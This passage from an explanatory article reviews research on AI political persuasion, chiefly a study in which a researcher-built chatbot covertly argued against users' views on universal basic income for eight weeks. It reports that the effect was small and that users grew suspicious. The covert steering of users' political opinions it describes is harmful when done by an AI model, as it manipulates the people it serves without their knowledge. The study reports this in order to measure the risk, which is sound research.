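Hackenburg and colleagues largely agree about the obstacles. They expect platforms to restrict access as AI improves, and doubt that many people would spend 14 minutes in such a conversation unless they were paid. They also cite research suggesting that messages differ much more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so reach may matter more for mass persuasion.

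### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a company that runs a popular chatbot could use the attention it already has to change users' minds without telling them. They built their own chatbot, and 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it.

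For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version of the chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used the normal chatbot and then had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

The covert version shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point with the covert version and 21 points with the open conversation.

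One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage mentions, 40% of the group never saw one. The mentions also had little effect. Among people who received the covert arguments because of the experiment, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert passages were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

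Timing probably explains part of the gap. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some covert mentions were weeks old by the final survey, and the September follow-up shows how much persuasion can fade. The estimated effect was larger, at 0.14, among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, though the researchers warn against reading this comparison as causal.

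Users of the covert version were also more likely to think that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. Those who had trusted the chatbot beforehand seemed to shift more than those who hadn't, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38), so it isn't clear evidence that a familiar chatbot becomes as influential as a friend.

The experiment had no human persuaders, so it doesn't show that people are better at this. A colleague who wanted to work basic income into a lunch conversation would also have to wait for an opening.

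Voters may also give AI more chances to persuade them by asking it for advice. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which about half of US adults said they used AI chatbots, and roughly a quarter said they used them daily. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter who asked Claude how to stop a candidate for mayor and was advised to vote for the incumbent. Such requests are still rare. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis from late September 2026, in which elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude, and requests for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%.

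### Newer models

Hackenburg and colleagues ran their four studies between October 2025 and May 2026, and AI companies have released newer models since. Velez and colleagues used one of these, Claude Sonnet 5. In a separate test, one open conversation with it shifted views on basic income by 0.82 standard deviations, compared with 0.56 for an older model, DeepSeek V3.2. That difference is suggestive but could be due to chance.

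A person who matched the AI in these studies might still lose to a current model. Linch tentatively expects the 2026 models to be somewhat more persuasive than earlier ones, and coaching improved the debaters by only about a point. But newer models aren't necessarily more persuasive. Simon notes that in the 2025 experiment, training a model specifically to persuade made more difference than its size. Developers could also train their models to refuse one-sided political requests.
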